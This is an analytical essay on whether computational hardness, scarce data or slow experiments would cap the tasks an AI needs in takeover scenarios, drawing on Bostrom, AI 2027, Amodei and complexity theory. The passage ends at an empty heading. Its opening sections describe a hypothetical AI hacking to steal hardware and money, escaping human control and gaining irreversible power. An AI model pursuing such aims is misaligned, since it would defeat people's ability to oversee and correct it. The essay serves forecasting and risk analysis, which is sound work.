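# What limits the tasks in AI takeover scenarios: hard computation, missing data or slow experiments

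## The tasks and the four questions to ask of each

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or many copies of one, gains power over people that they cannot take back. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have written scenarios of how it might happen. Nearly all these scenarios require the AI to do difficult practical work, such as improving AI software, breaking into computers, designing new materials or machines, and organising a large industrial build-up. How fast the AI could do this work affects whether a scenario is plausible and how much warning people would have.

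Writers disagree sharply about how fast an AI could do these tasks. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system much smarter than people would learn from far less evidence than they need and would have little trouble building powerful technology of its own. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares treat living cells as proof that tiny self-copying machinery is physically possible. Critics reply that even when the laws of physics are known, calculating exactly what a complicated object will do can take more computing power than anyone will ever have. They add that developing new technology usually involves prototypes that fail, and each failure takes up days or months.

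Much of this argument stays general. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs starts inventing. Epoch complains that almost nobody has worked out how hard any such technology is to build. The only public attempt it could think of that starts from explicit assumptions about the AI is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double in weeks. Epoch advises picking one technology and defining it concretely, stating what the AI can do, and only then estimating the time or resources needed. This is good advice for less exotic work too, because the limits on codebreaking probably have little to do with the limits on chemistry.

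### What the scenarios ask for

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his list of six skills that an AI seeking control would want. Two of them, strategy and social manipulation, depend mostly on how people react. The other four (improving AI, hacking, technology research and making money) break down into more technical tasks, and published research shows what limits six of those tasks.

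AI research comes first because succeeding at it could give an AI the skills for the other tasks. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025, a fictional company automates its coding and then its research, and has vastly superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In the scenario's timeline, AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 4 when it overtakes the best human coders and by a factor of 2,000 when it reaches superintelligence.

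Bostrom's AI would hack to steal hardware and money and to escape human control. Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that hacking would frighten people before bioterrorism did, partly because AI was improving so quickly at code. Hacking covers two tasks with very different limits. One is finding mistakes that programmers made in software, and the other is breaking encryption, which means attacking mathematical problems that experts chose because they seemed hard.

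In Bostrom's account, technology research would give an AI military force, surveillance or space transport. Much of this research is molecular design, which means working out which arrangement of atoms will have a wanted property. The best public record of such work comes from medicines and ordinary materials. Chip layout, the placing and wiring of a chip's components, matters because better chips mean more or faster AI. In AI 2027, China falls behind largely because it lacks enough computing power. Logistics planning is possibly the most widely needed of the six tasks. The robot build-up in AI 2027 depends on parts and materials reaching factories on time.

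Even an AI that did all of this well might not gain control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading-group guide also quotes, objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without bringing such a gain in power. His objection concerns what an AI could achieve with its skills. How fast it could use them is a separate question that is easier to answer.

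### What limits intelligence

The most useful starting point is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In this essay about the good that AI might do, he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and able to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. His later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same definition, so the first essay's account of what would limit such a system also applies to dangerous uses.

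Amodei borrows an idea from economics. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He proposes to treat intelligence the same way and ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He guesses that five factors become limiting when intelligence is plentiful.

One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. A big project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten. Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

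He uses "intrinsic complexity" to refer to systems that nobody can predict far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

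Four questions follow from the list, and they apply to each of the six tasks:

1. Is the task hard in the worst case? A task is hard in this sense if no method is fast on every instance, an instance being one particular case of the problem, such as one list of addresses to visit. Many planning problems are NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method for all instances exists unless a famous conjecture in mathematics is false.
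2. Do good-enough heuristics exist? A heuristic is a method that usually gives good answers without guaranteeing them.
3. Are the data there? Data scarcity is a lack of measurements that more reasoning cannot replace.
4. How long does each test take? The wait between starting an experiment and having its result is its latency. One cycle of designing, making and testing, whose result informs the next, is a round. When rounds have to follow one another, the total time is roughly their number multiplied by the length of each.

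The first two questions broaden Amodei's category of intrinsic complexity. His example is chaos, but a problem can also be too hard for a computer because it has too many combinations to search. The third question comes from what he calls the need for data. The fourth comes from the speed of the outside world and also covers physical laws, because Amodei calls them a starker version of the same point.

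This report leaves out constraints from humans. Amodei counts them as a limit because a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people, but an AI bent on takeover would not have that reluctance. People could still notice and resist it, but how well they would do so is a question about institutions that needs a separate answer.

Some readers think Amodei gives his limits too much weight. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter could not see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. That is a fair objection to treating the limits as permanent, but Amodei expects intelligence to work around many of them over time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals. He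 is firmer about the limited value of still more intelligence. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective in some areas than 100 million geniuses. Neither side can settle this in general, because a workaround that takes ten years to build doesn't help anyone who needs the result in two.

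### Finding the main bottleneck

Most tasks run into several of these limits at once, so it helps to know which one matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement has a homely illustration, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. Swap the horse for a car ten times as fast and the travel shrinks to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The trip now takes 1.2 hours, so it is 2.5 times as fast and not ten. In general, if a share *s* of the time goes on something that becomes *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by

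1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If *s* is two thirds, even an infinitely fast car only triples the overall speed. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It assumes that the parts of a job stay fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they don't, because better thinking can often replace a test.

A task's main bottleneck is the limit whose removal would shorten the time to success the most. We can identify it by imagining the limits on computation, data and experiments removed one at a time, and estimating how long the task would take in each case. In the first case, any calculation on the information at hand finishes instantly; in the second, every relevant measurement anyone has ever made is available at the start; and in the third, each experiment finishes the moment it begins. The estimate for computation should include the time saved on tests that better reasoning makes unnecessary.

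Suppose a baker wants to make a good loaf from a local flour that is new to the shop. The dough rises overnight, so each trial takes 24 hours, and the baker then spends an hour working out what to change. Getting a good loaf takes 20 trials, one after another. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| What becomes free | Trials needed | Time per trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 hours | 500 hours (about 3 weeks) |
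| Computation | 15 | 24 hours | 360 hours (15 days) |
| Data | 4 | 25 hours | 100 hours (about 4 days) |
| Experiments | 20 | 1 hour | 20 hours |

Free computation removes the hour of thought. On these figures, it also removes five of the trials, because a perfect reasoner learns more from each failed loaf. Free data is equivalent to having the notebook of someone who has baked with this flour for years. Free experiments help most, so experiments are the main bottleneck here.

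The test can't always separate missing data from slow experiments, because people often get missing data by running experiments. If instant experiments would help a task only slightly more than complete data would, that is weak evidence that slow experiments are the limit. The distinction is clearer when the missing information is about the past or held by someone else, since new experiments can't supply it. A faster oven, for example, wouldn't give a baker a record of what the neighbourhood bought last winter.

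The result also depends on how good the bread has to be. The good-enough threshold is the quality an answer must reach for the task to succeed. If edible bread will do, a standard recipe probably works the first time, so there is no significant bottleneck. But finding the best possible loaf by trying every recipe is impractical. A recipe with ten ingredients and oven settings to vary, each at ten possible levels, has ten billion versions. A bakery with a thousand ovens, each baking one loaf a day, would need about 27,000 years to try them all.

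Choosing tests cleverly could shrink that number enormously. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* that one bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by probability. Since 2 to the power of 34 is more than ten billion, 34 perfectly chosen yes-or-no tests could single out one recipe. A baker learns far less than that from a real loaf, and mainly about similar recipes. The two camps disagree mostly about where a task falls between 34 tests and ten billion.

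Thresholds differ just as widely among the six tasks. A delivery route 2% longer than the shortest one is still usable, but an encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the data.

Deadlines matter in a similar way. If the baker's shop opens in a month, 500 hours is fast enough. If it opens in a week, instant computation would not be enough, but either instant data or instant experiments would be. If it opens in two days, only instant experiments would be enough. An argument that some limit "would not stop" an AI is therefore incomplete unless it states a deadline.

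The bottleneck in a long task can change partway through. Amodei says that data, slow experiments and the complexity of the body limit early medical research, and that human constraints come in later, with clinical trials. Similarly, once the baker has a recipe, he might start supplying 40 cafés every morning, and the difficulty would then be planning the delivery route rather than getting flour and ovens. A van could visit 40 addresses in about 8 × 10^47 different orders, far too many to check one by one, but a driver with a map can usually find a route that delivers the bread before breakfast.

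## What a proof of hardness rules out

The baker's delivery problem is an instance of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of places. Computer scientists proved it NP-hard in the 1970s. The proof applies to methods that find the shortest route for every possible list, however long, whereas the baker only needs a decent route through 40 particular addresses. How much the proof limits the baker depends on exactly what "NP-hard" means.

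### Finding an answer and checking one

Some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle can be painstaking but anyone can check a completed grid in seconds. Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users, and there are far too many sets to try.

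Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*, which might be the number of addresses, people or blanks in a grid. A method runs in polynomial time if its steps never exceed a constant multiple of some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route through these addresses shorter than 60 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because the evidence for a "yes" is a route, and a computer can check its length by adding up the legs. Every problem in P also belongs to NP, since a computer can check an answer by solving the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any problem outside P.

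The table shows why polynomial time is the dividing line. It gives running times on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

| Steps needed | *n* = 20 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 0.4 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| *n*³ | 8 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2ⁿ | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The last figure is almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster machines hardly help with the bottom row. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle an input ten times as large if the method takes *n*³ steps, but only ten items larger if it takes 2ⁿ. Polynomial methods aren't always quick, though, and one that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless even for ten addresses.

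### Translating one problem into another

A reduction is a quick translation of one problem into another that keeps the answer the same. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can be translated into SAT (short for satisfiability). SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a whole logical formula true. Each country gets three variables: "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". For each country, one line of the formula requires at least one of its three variables to be true. For each border and each colour, another line forbids both neighbours from having that colour. Any choice that makes every line true gives a colouring, so a fast method for SAT would also give a fast method for colouring maps.

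In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT. A program for checking answers works in simple logical steps, so a formula can describe a complete run of it. Making the formula true means finding an answer that passes the check.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it. Translating delivery routing into SAT shows only that routing is no harder than SAT. To prove that routing is NP-hard, someone had to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Researchers have now shown that tens of thousands of problems translate into one another, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. For some harder problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever misbehave, no method always works, however long it runs.

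NP-hardness therefore means exactly this: unless P = NP, no method solves every instance of the problem exactly in polynomial time.

### Whether P equals NP

Nobody has settled whether P and NP differ. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow called this the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, and Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast method for SAT without finding one, and such a method would bring fast methods for everything else in NP. He finds the second reason more compelling, but admits that neither is a proof.

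In October, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on. The hypothesis holds that SAT with at most three variables per line needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many experts were also extremely confident about the best possible speed for multiplying large tables of numbers. OpenAI proved them wrong in November. These surprises make P = NP a little easier to imagine, but they are still far from proving it, because neither result gives a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem.

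The strongest recent result is that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November. This is a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The Anthropic proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table of numbers, which is a sum of products of its entries, takes more operations than any polynomial in *n* allows. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P ≠ NP is still unproved, because calculations of this kind may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a limit on them needn't apply to everything a computer can do.

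Aaronson now feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. When OpenAI released its solutions to 372 open problems in October, he pointed out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that its model had solved under a tenth of the problems it tried. One reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is effectively betting that people would have failed for centuries. The objection seems fair, given how confident his forecast is, but public attempts don't yet support it. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes AI agents that proved 457 small results in about twenty hours without bringing an answer any closer.

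Nearly everyone already assumes that P ≠ NP, so a proof of it would change little in practice. Even a proof that P = NP might have little practical effect, if the method it supplied were too slow to run.

### How large is large?

Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows as *n* increases without limit, but any actual delivery round has a fixed size. The best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem take roughly 2ⁿ steps. For the baker's 40 addresses, that is about 10¹² steps, multiplied by a thousand or so for bookkeeping. This calculation is heavy but possible, unlike checking all 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders.

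A method can also be fast in theory and useless on problems of any size that people will meet. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every fixed *c* above zero. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method still tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the lines of the formula). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large.

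The new method for solving SAT doesn't help with delivery routes, even in theory. Translating a route problem into SAT produces far more variables than addresses, which wipes out the gain, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Such translations, called reductions, are useful for sorting problems into those with polynomial-time methods and those without, but they are too coarse to show how long any one problem takes.

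### Settling for a guaranteed approximation

Many NP-hard problems become manageable once the answer doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose some pairs of wedding guests are feuding, and the couple want to remove as few people as possible from the guest list so that no feuding pair remains. This is the vertex cover problem, and it is NP-hard. But a simple method never removes more than twice the minimum. The couple pick any feuding pair still on the list, remove both people, and repeat until no feuding pair is left. No guest belongs to more than one of the removed pairs, and any solution must remove at least one person from each of them, so removing both at most doubles the number.

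Suppose instead that everyone comes, and the couple want to divide the guests between two tables so that as many feuding pairs as possible sit apart. This is Max-Cut, also NP-hard. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method, which works in three steps:

1. Give every guest an arrow of length one. In a real seating plan each arrow would point either up or down, depending on the table. The method lets arrows point in any direction, in a space with as many dimensions as there are guests.
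2. Score each feuding pair as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. Opposite arrows score 1 and identical ones score 0. A technique called semidefinite programming quickly finds the arrows with essentially the highest total score. Real seating plans are a special case, so the best plan can't beat that score.
3. Slice the space in two through its centre, in a random direction, and seat the guests according to the side their arrows are on. The slice separates a pair with probability θ/π, with θ in radians.

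The probability that the slice separates a pair, divided by the pair's score, is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees. A pair at that angle scores 0.845 and is separated with probability 0.742, which is about 0.878 of its score. So on average the method separates at least 0.878 times as many pairs as the best possible plan. If the best plan separates 800 pairs, the method averages at least 702.

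An approximation guarantee for one problem doesn't necessarily carry over to another, even when exact answers do. Suppose a host has invited 1,000 guests and must remove at least 500 so that no two who remain are feuding. Solving vertex cover exactly finds the smallest set of guests to remove, and the 500 who remain are the largest group without a feud. But a method guaranteed only to remove at most twice the minimum could remove all 1,000, leaving no guests.

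### What the Unique Games theorem settles

For years nobody knew whether any method could improve on 0.878. The answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is enough.

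In a unique game, each point in a network gets one of a fixed set of labels. Every link has a rule that pairs the labels at its two ends, so choosing one label determines the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each label at one starting point and following the rules from there. This method can fail when a few unknown rules have to be broken, because following one of them mislabels the points after it. Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some labelling satisfies nearly all the rules from networks in which every labelling satisfies only a small fraction. For instance, with enough labels, it would be NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some labelling satisfies 99% of the rules from networks in which none satisfies more than 1%.

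An OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and the company released the proof on 6 October 2026. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified it. The main consequence, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, is that for a large number of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, the technique behind the arrows. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told him that the model's proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction.

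OpenAI's model also found direct proofs for the two wedding problems, without the conjecture. They appear in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue that Fortnow had an AI compile. The proofs show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum above the Goemans–Williamson figure for Max-Cut, or any fixed multiple of the optimum below two for vertex cover. When Fortnow discussed the vertex cover limit in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the blog Computational Complexity, the limit still depended on assumptions that he said nobody could be completely sure of.

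So no method can offer a better guarantee on these problems, but one could still find better answers in practice. A guarantee has to hold even for the worst input anyone could construct. Another method might find the best seating plan for every ordinary guest list without contradicting the theorem.

The arrows also show how good a particular plan is. Suppose their total score is 820 and a heuristic finds a plan that separates 800 pairs. No plan can separate more than 820, so this one is at most 2.4% worse than the best. This percentage is called the optimality gap. Someone who would accept a gap of 5% can stop there without finding the best plan.

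### Ordinary inputs and random ones

Programs that solve SAT do far better in practice than worst-case theory suggests. In the standard approach, conflict-driven clause learning, the program guesses a value for one variable, works out what that forces, and guesses again when nothing more follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces the cause and adds a rule to the formula that prevents the same conflict from recurring.

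A three-colour map of Europe shows why this can save so much work. Suppose the program makes France red and Belgium green. Germany borders both, so it has to be blue. Luxembourg borders all three, so no colour is left for it. The program records that France can't be red while Belgium is green, whatever colours other countries have. After recording a few more rules like this, it has proved that no three-colour map exists. A map of 40 countries has about 10¹⁹ possible colourings, and the program can rule them all out without trying colours for other countries, such as Spain.

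Formulas from practical work often have this kind of local structure, because people build chips and timetables from parts that interact mainly with a few others. Where the structure doesn't suit the method, the same programs can fail even on small problems. For example, a plain clause-learning solver would run practically forever trying to determine whether 51 pigeons fit into 50 holes with no more than one per hole.

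Something similar happens with linear programs, which are problems of finding the best plan when both the goal and the limits are simple sums, such as the most profitable mix of loaves for a given amount of flour and oven time. The classic method, called the simplex method, treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves from corner to corner, improving the profit each time. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built examples with *n* variables on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners, but on practical problems it usually needs few moves. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later helped to explain why. They showed that if you make small random changes to the numbers in any bad example, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average. Measurements of flour and oven time contain small errors, so the exact numbers of a bad example are unlikely to arise by accident.

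However, Klee and Minty had found a weakness in one method, and linear programming itself is easy. Leonid Khachiyan used a different technique to prove in 1979 that it is in P. It becomes NP-hard only if the answers must be whole numbers.

Fortnow thinks that good solvers and AI already provide most of what people once hoped to get from P = NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he asks what P = NP would let anyone do today, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do by other means. He may mean this less strongly than it sounds, because a month later he wrote that P = NP would speed up the search for cures.

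Codebreaking is the exception because encryption needs average-case hardness, meaning that randomly drawn instances are hard to solve. A problem can be NP-hard even if only one instance in a million is hard to solve. A code based on such a problem would be worthless because almost every key would be easy to find. Proving P ≠ NP therefore wouldn't show that any code is safe. Basu and Sabin point out that AI could still find shortcuts through the mathematics behind encryption. Code designers favor lattice problems partly because proofs link the difficulty of random instances to that of the worst ones.

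How hard random instances are also depends on how they are generated. In the early 1990s, researchers generated random SAT formulas with three variables per clause. When there were few clauses per variable, solvers quickly found a solution, and when there were many, they found a contradiction fairly soon. The hardest formulas had about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which about half of the formulas have a solution.

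### What quantum computers would change

Quantum computers search faster than ordinary machines but, as the banner on Aaronson's blog says, they won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel". Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find one marked item among *N* in about √*N* steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if it can only test guesses. For 100 true-or-false variables, that reduces 2¹⁰⁰ steps to about 2⁵⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search would take 13 days instead of 4 × 10¹³ years, although real quantum computers are much slower than that. With 200 variables, the quantum search would also take 4 × 10¹³ years.

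Quantum computers offer larger speedups only on problems with the right kind of pattern. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that splits a large number into its prime factors in polynomial time, by detecting a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. A big enough quantum computer could therefore break encryption that relies on factoring. But nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, so Shor's method doesn't give a fast way to plan routes or timetables.

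## The argument that hard problems cap what AI can do

If no computer can solve every NP-hard problem quickly, a superintelligent one can't either. Several writers have concluded that great intelligence would achieve less than people hope or fear. The fullest statement of their argument comes from an opponent, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Slightly condensed, it runs:

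1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to do are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can solve problems of that kind except at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than other agents do.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

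If all the premises hold, even superhuman AI would change little. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on every premise, and Gwern considers each of the first five questionable or false. The argument's supporters start from particular cases, which are more persuasive than the full list, rather than asserting every premise.

### Limits that people share

Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it started, gives a recent version of this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He complains that people who fear AI credit future machines with godlike powers of calculation on the basis of the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition. Hardness does have a technical definition, and theorems about it cover every possible method, including those only a superintelligence could think of. His examples of hard problems include planning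 a trip through several cities and filling a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. Such problems come up often in ordinary life, so he expects them to limit AIs much as they limit people.

The comparison with people weakens his case, because people have done a great deal despite those problems. Aaronson (2017) argues in *P ?= NP* that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to take over. They would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. If P ≠ NP limits computers, it plausibly limits brains too, so we can't use it to predict which would win.

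Mathematical problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, overlooked this in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can push back that boundary "need never fear for lack of work". Aaronson's *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would keep human mathematicians employed. P ≠ NP suggests only that machines, once they overtake us, will have no general recipe for mathematical discovery either. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that Myhrvold told an audience that year he expected AI to catch up with people eventually, though only after at least one more "miracle".

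### Naam's numbers

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam makes a narrower argument against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, at ever greater speed. He suspects that designing minds is like computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet the field still struggles because even its fastest approximate methods take about *N*² steps for a system of size *N*.

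Suppose that reaching ability level *L* takes effort proportional to *L*², and that a team at level 1 has built an AI at level 2. Given as much time as the team had, the AI does twice as much work on designing its successor. Naam originally took the square root of 2, about 1.41, and concluded that the successor would be only about 70% as able as its designer. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as able with almost no effort. Naam's calculation is also inconsistent, because by the same rule the team could only have built an AI at level 1.

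Naam has since corrected the scale. If the team took a year to reach level 2, reaching level *L* takes *L*²/4 years of the team's work. The AI does two team-years of work in its first year, enough to reach level 2.83, an improvement of about 40%. The next improvement is 19%, and the gains keep shrinking as the level approaches 4.

| | Original rule | Corrected rule | Corrected rule, keeping earlier work |
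|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 1.19 | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Long run | falls to 1 | rises to 4 | gains almost 2 each time |

Under Naam's rule, each AI designs its successor from scratch. The last column assumes instead that each AI starts from its own design. The first AI's two team-years then add to the one that the team already spent, and three team-years are enough to reach level 3.46. This removes the ceiling, but progress is steady rather than explosive.

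The ceiling also stays at 4 only if the hardware is fixed. Ten times as many computers, running ten copies that worked together perfectly, would raise it to 40. Even level 4 is four times the ability of the whole team that built the first AI. Naam doubts that the first smarter-than-human AI would come close to matching everyone who contributed to it and its chips, but under his rule a weaker start only delays the approach to the same ceiling. Gwern makes the related point that the people who first predicted an intelligence explosion worried that it would stop somewhere far above the human level, and didn't say that it would go on forever.

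Naam cites Intel as practical evidence. Tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores there design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop produced doublings at a roughly constant pace and no sudden takeoff. But decades of doublings don't fit a formula in which ability doubles once and stops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, also notes that chipmakers kept adding people and money to the loop, so the doublings are weak evidence about what it could do unaided.

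In a follow-up post, Naam considered it "not at all unlikely" that the difficulty of raising intelligence grows exponentially. If so, he gives the AI much worse prospects. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold increase in computing adds only about 10 to the largest *n* that can be solved. The table shows how far more computing would raise that limit, assuming it is 100 on present machines.

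| Steps needed | 1,000 times the computing | 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.01ⁿ | 794 | 1,488 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |

Premise 3 requires something like the bottom row. That means assuming that no better method exists, that the instances at hand are as hard as the worst ones, and that only an exact answer will do. Exponential growth alone isn't enough, as the row for 1.01ⁿ shows. Aaronson observes, though, that for most of the hard problems people care about, the running time of known methods grows by a factor well above 1 with each added item.

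It's also unclear what *n* would be when the problem is "design a better AI". A hardness theorem needs an exactly defined problem whose instances have a size, so Adams's complaint that "intelligence" has no technical definition counts against Naam too. Economists avoid this difficulty by modelling the speed of improvement as *kA*^*r*, where *A* is the AI's ability and *k* is a constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth slows down if *r* is below 0, is steady at 0, is exponential at 1, and is faster than exponential above 1. The steady progress in the last column of the first table corresponds to an *r* of about 0. Complexity theory can't supply the value of *r*, so it has to be estimated from the record of AI research. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, an early reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the whole question to guessing the number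 of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### What chess ratings measure

In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), looked for diminishing returns in chess, a field with good records. He pointed out that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of the programs' methods had both grown exponentially. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available points in their games.

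Felten reasoned that if machine design works like chess, an AI's speed of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow with time *T* roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. He found this very plausible but said that nobody could know.

Readers objected that Elo is itself logarithmic. On a scale where every 100 Elo points multiplies a player's strength by about 1.78, the ratio of 64 to 36, the same programs improved exponentially. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten defended Elo as the natural measure because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Those classes show what chess officials find convenient, but not how much an extra 200 points matters to someone who needs to win.

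Gwern uses chess to show how much steady rating gains can matter. Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358. That 476-point gap gives the program an expected score of 94%. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. At the steady 50 points a year that Felten reports, programs would go from being evenly matched with Carlsen to near-certain victory in such a match in under ten years.

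Felten has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the scale but on the fact that nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes one mistake in a hundred moves and a game lasts fifty moves. By Felten's rough estimate, it plays half its games perfectly, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, and its rating is at most about 200 points below perfection. Felten put perfect play at around 3600 and the strongest program of the time at perhaps 3500, which left little room for improvement however intelligent later programs were.

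On many useful tasks, superhuman planning can add little because existing methods already work so well, not because the tasks are hard. If a company's delivery routes are already within 2% of the shortest possible, no planner can shorten them by more than 2%.

### Ways round a hard problem

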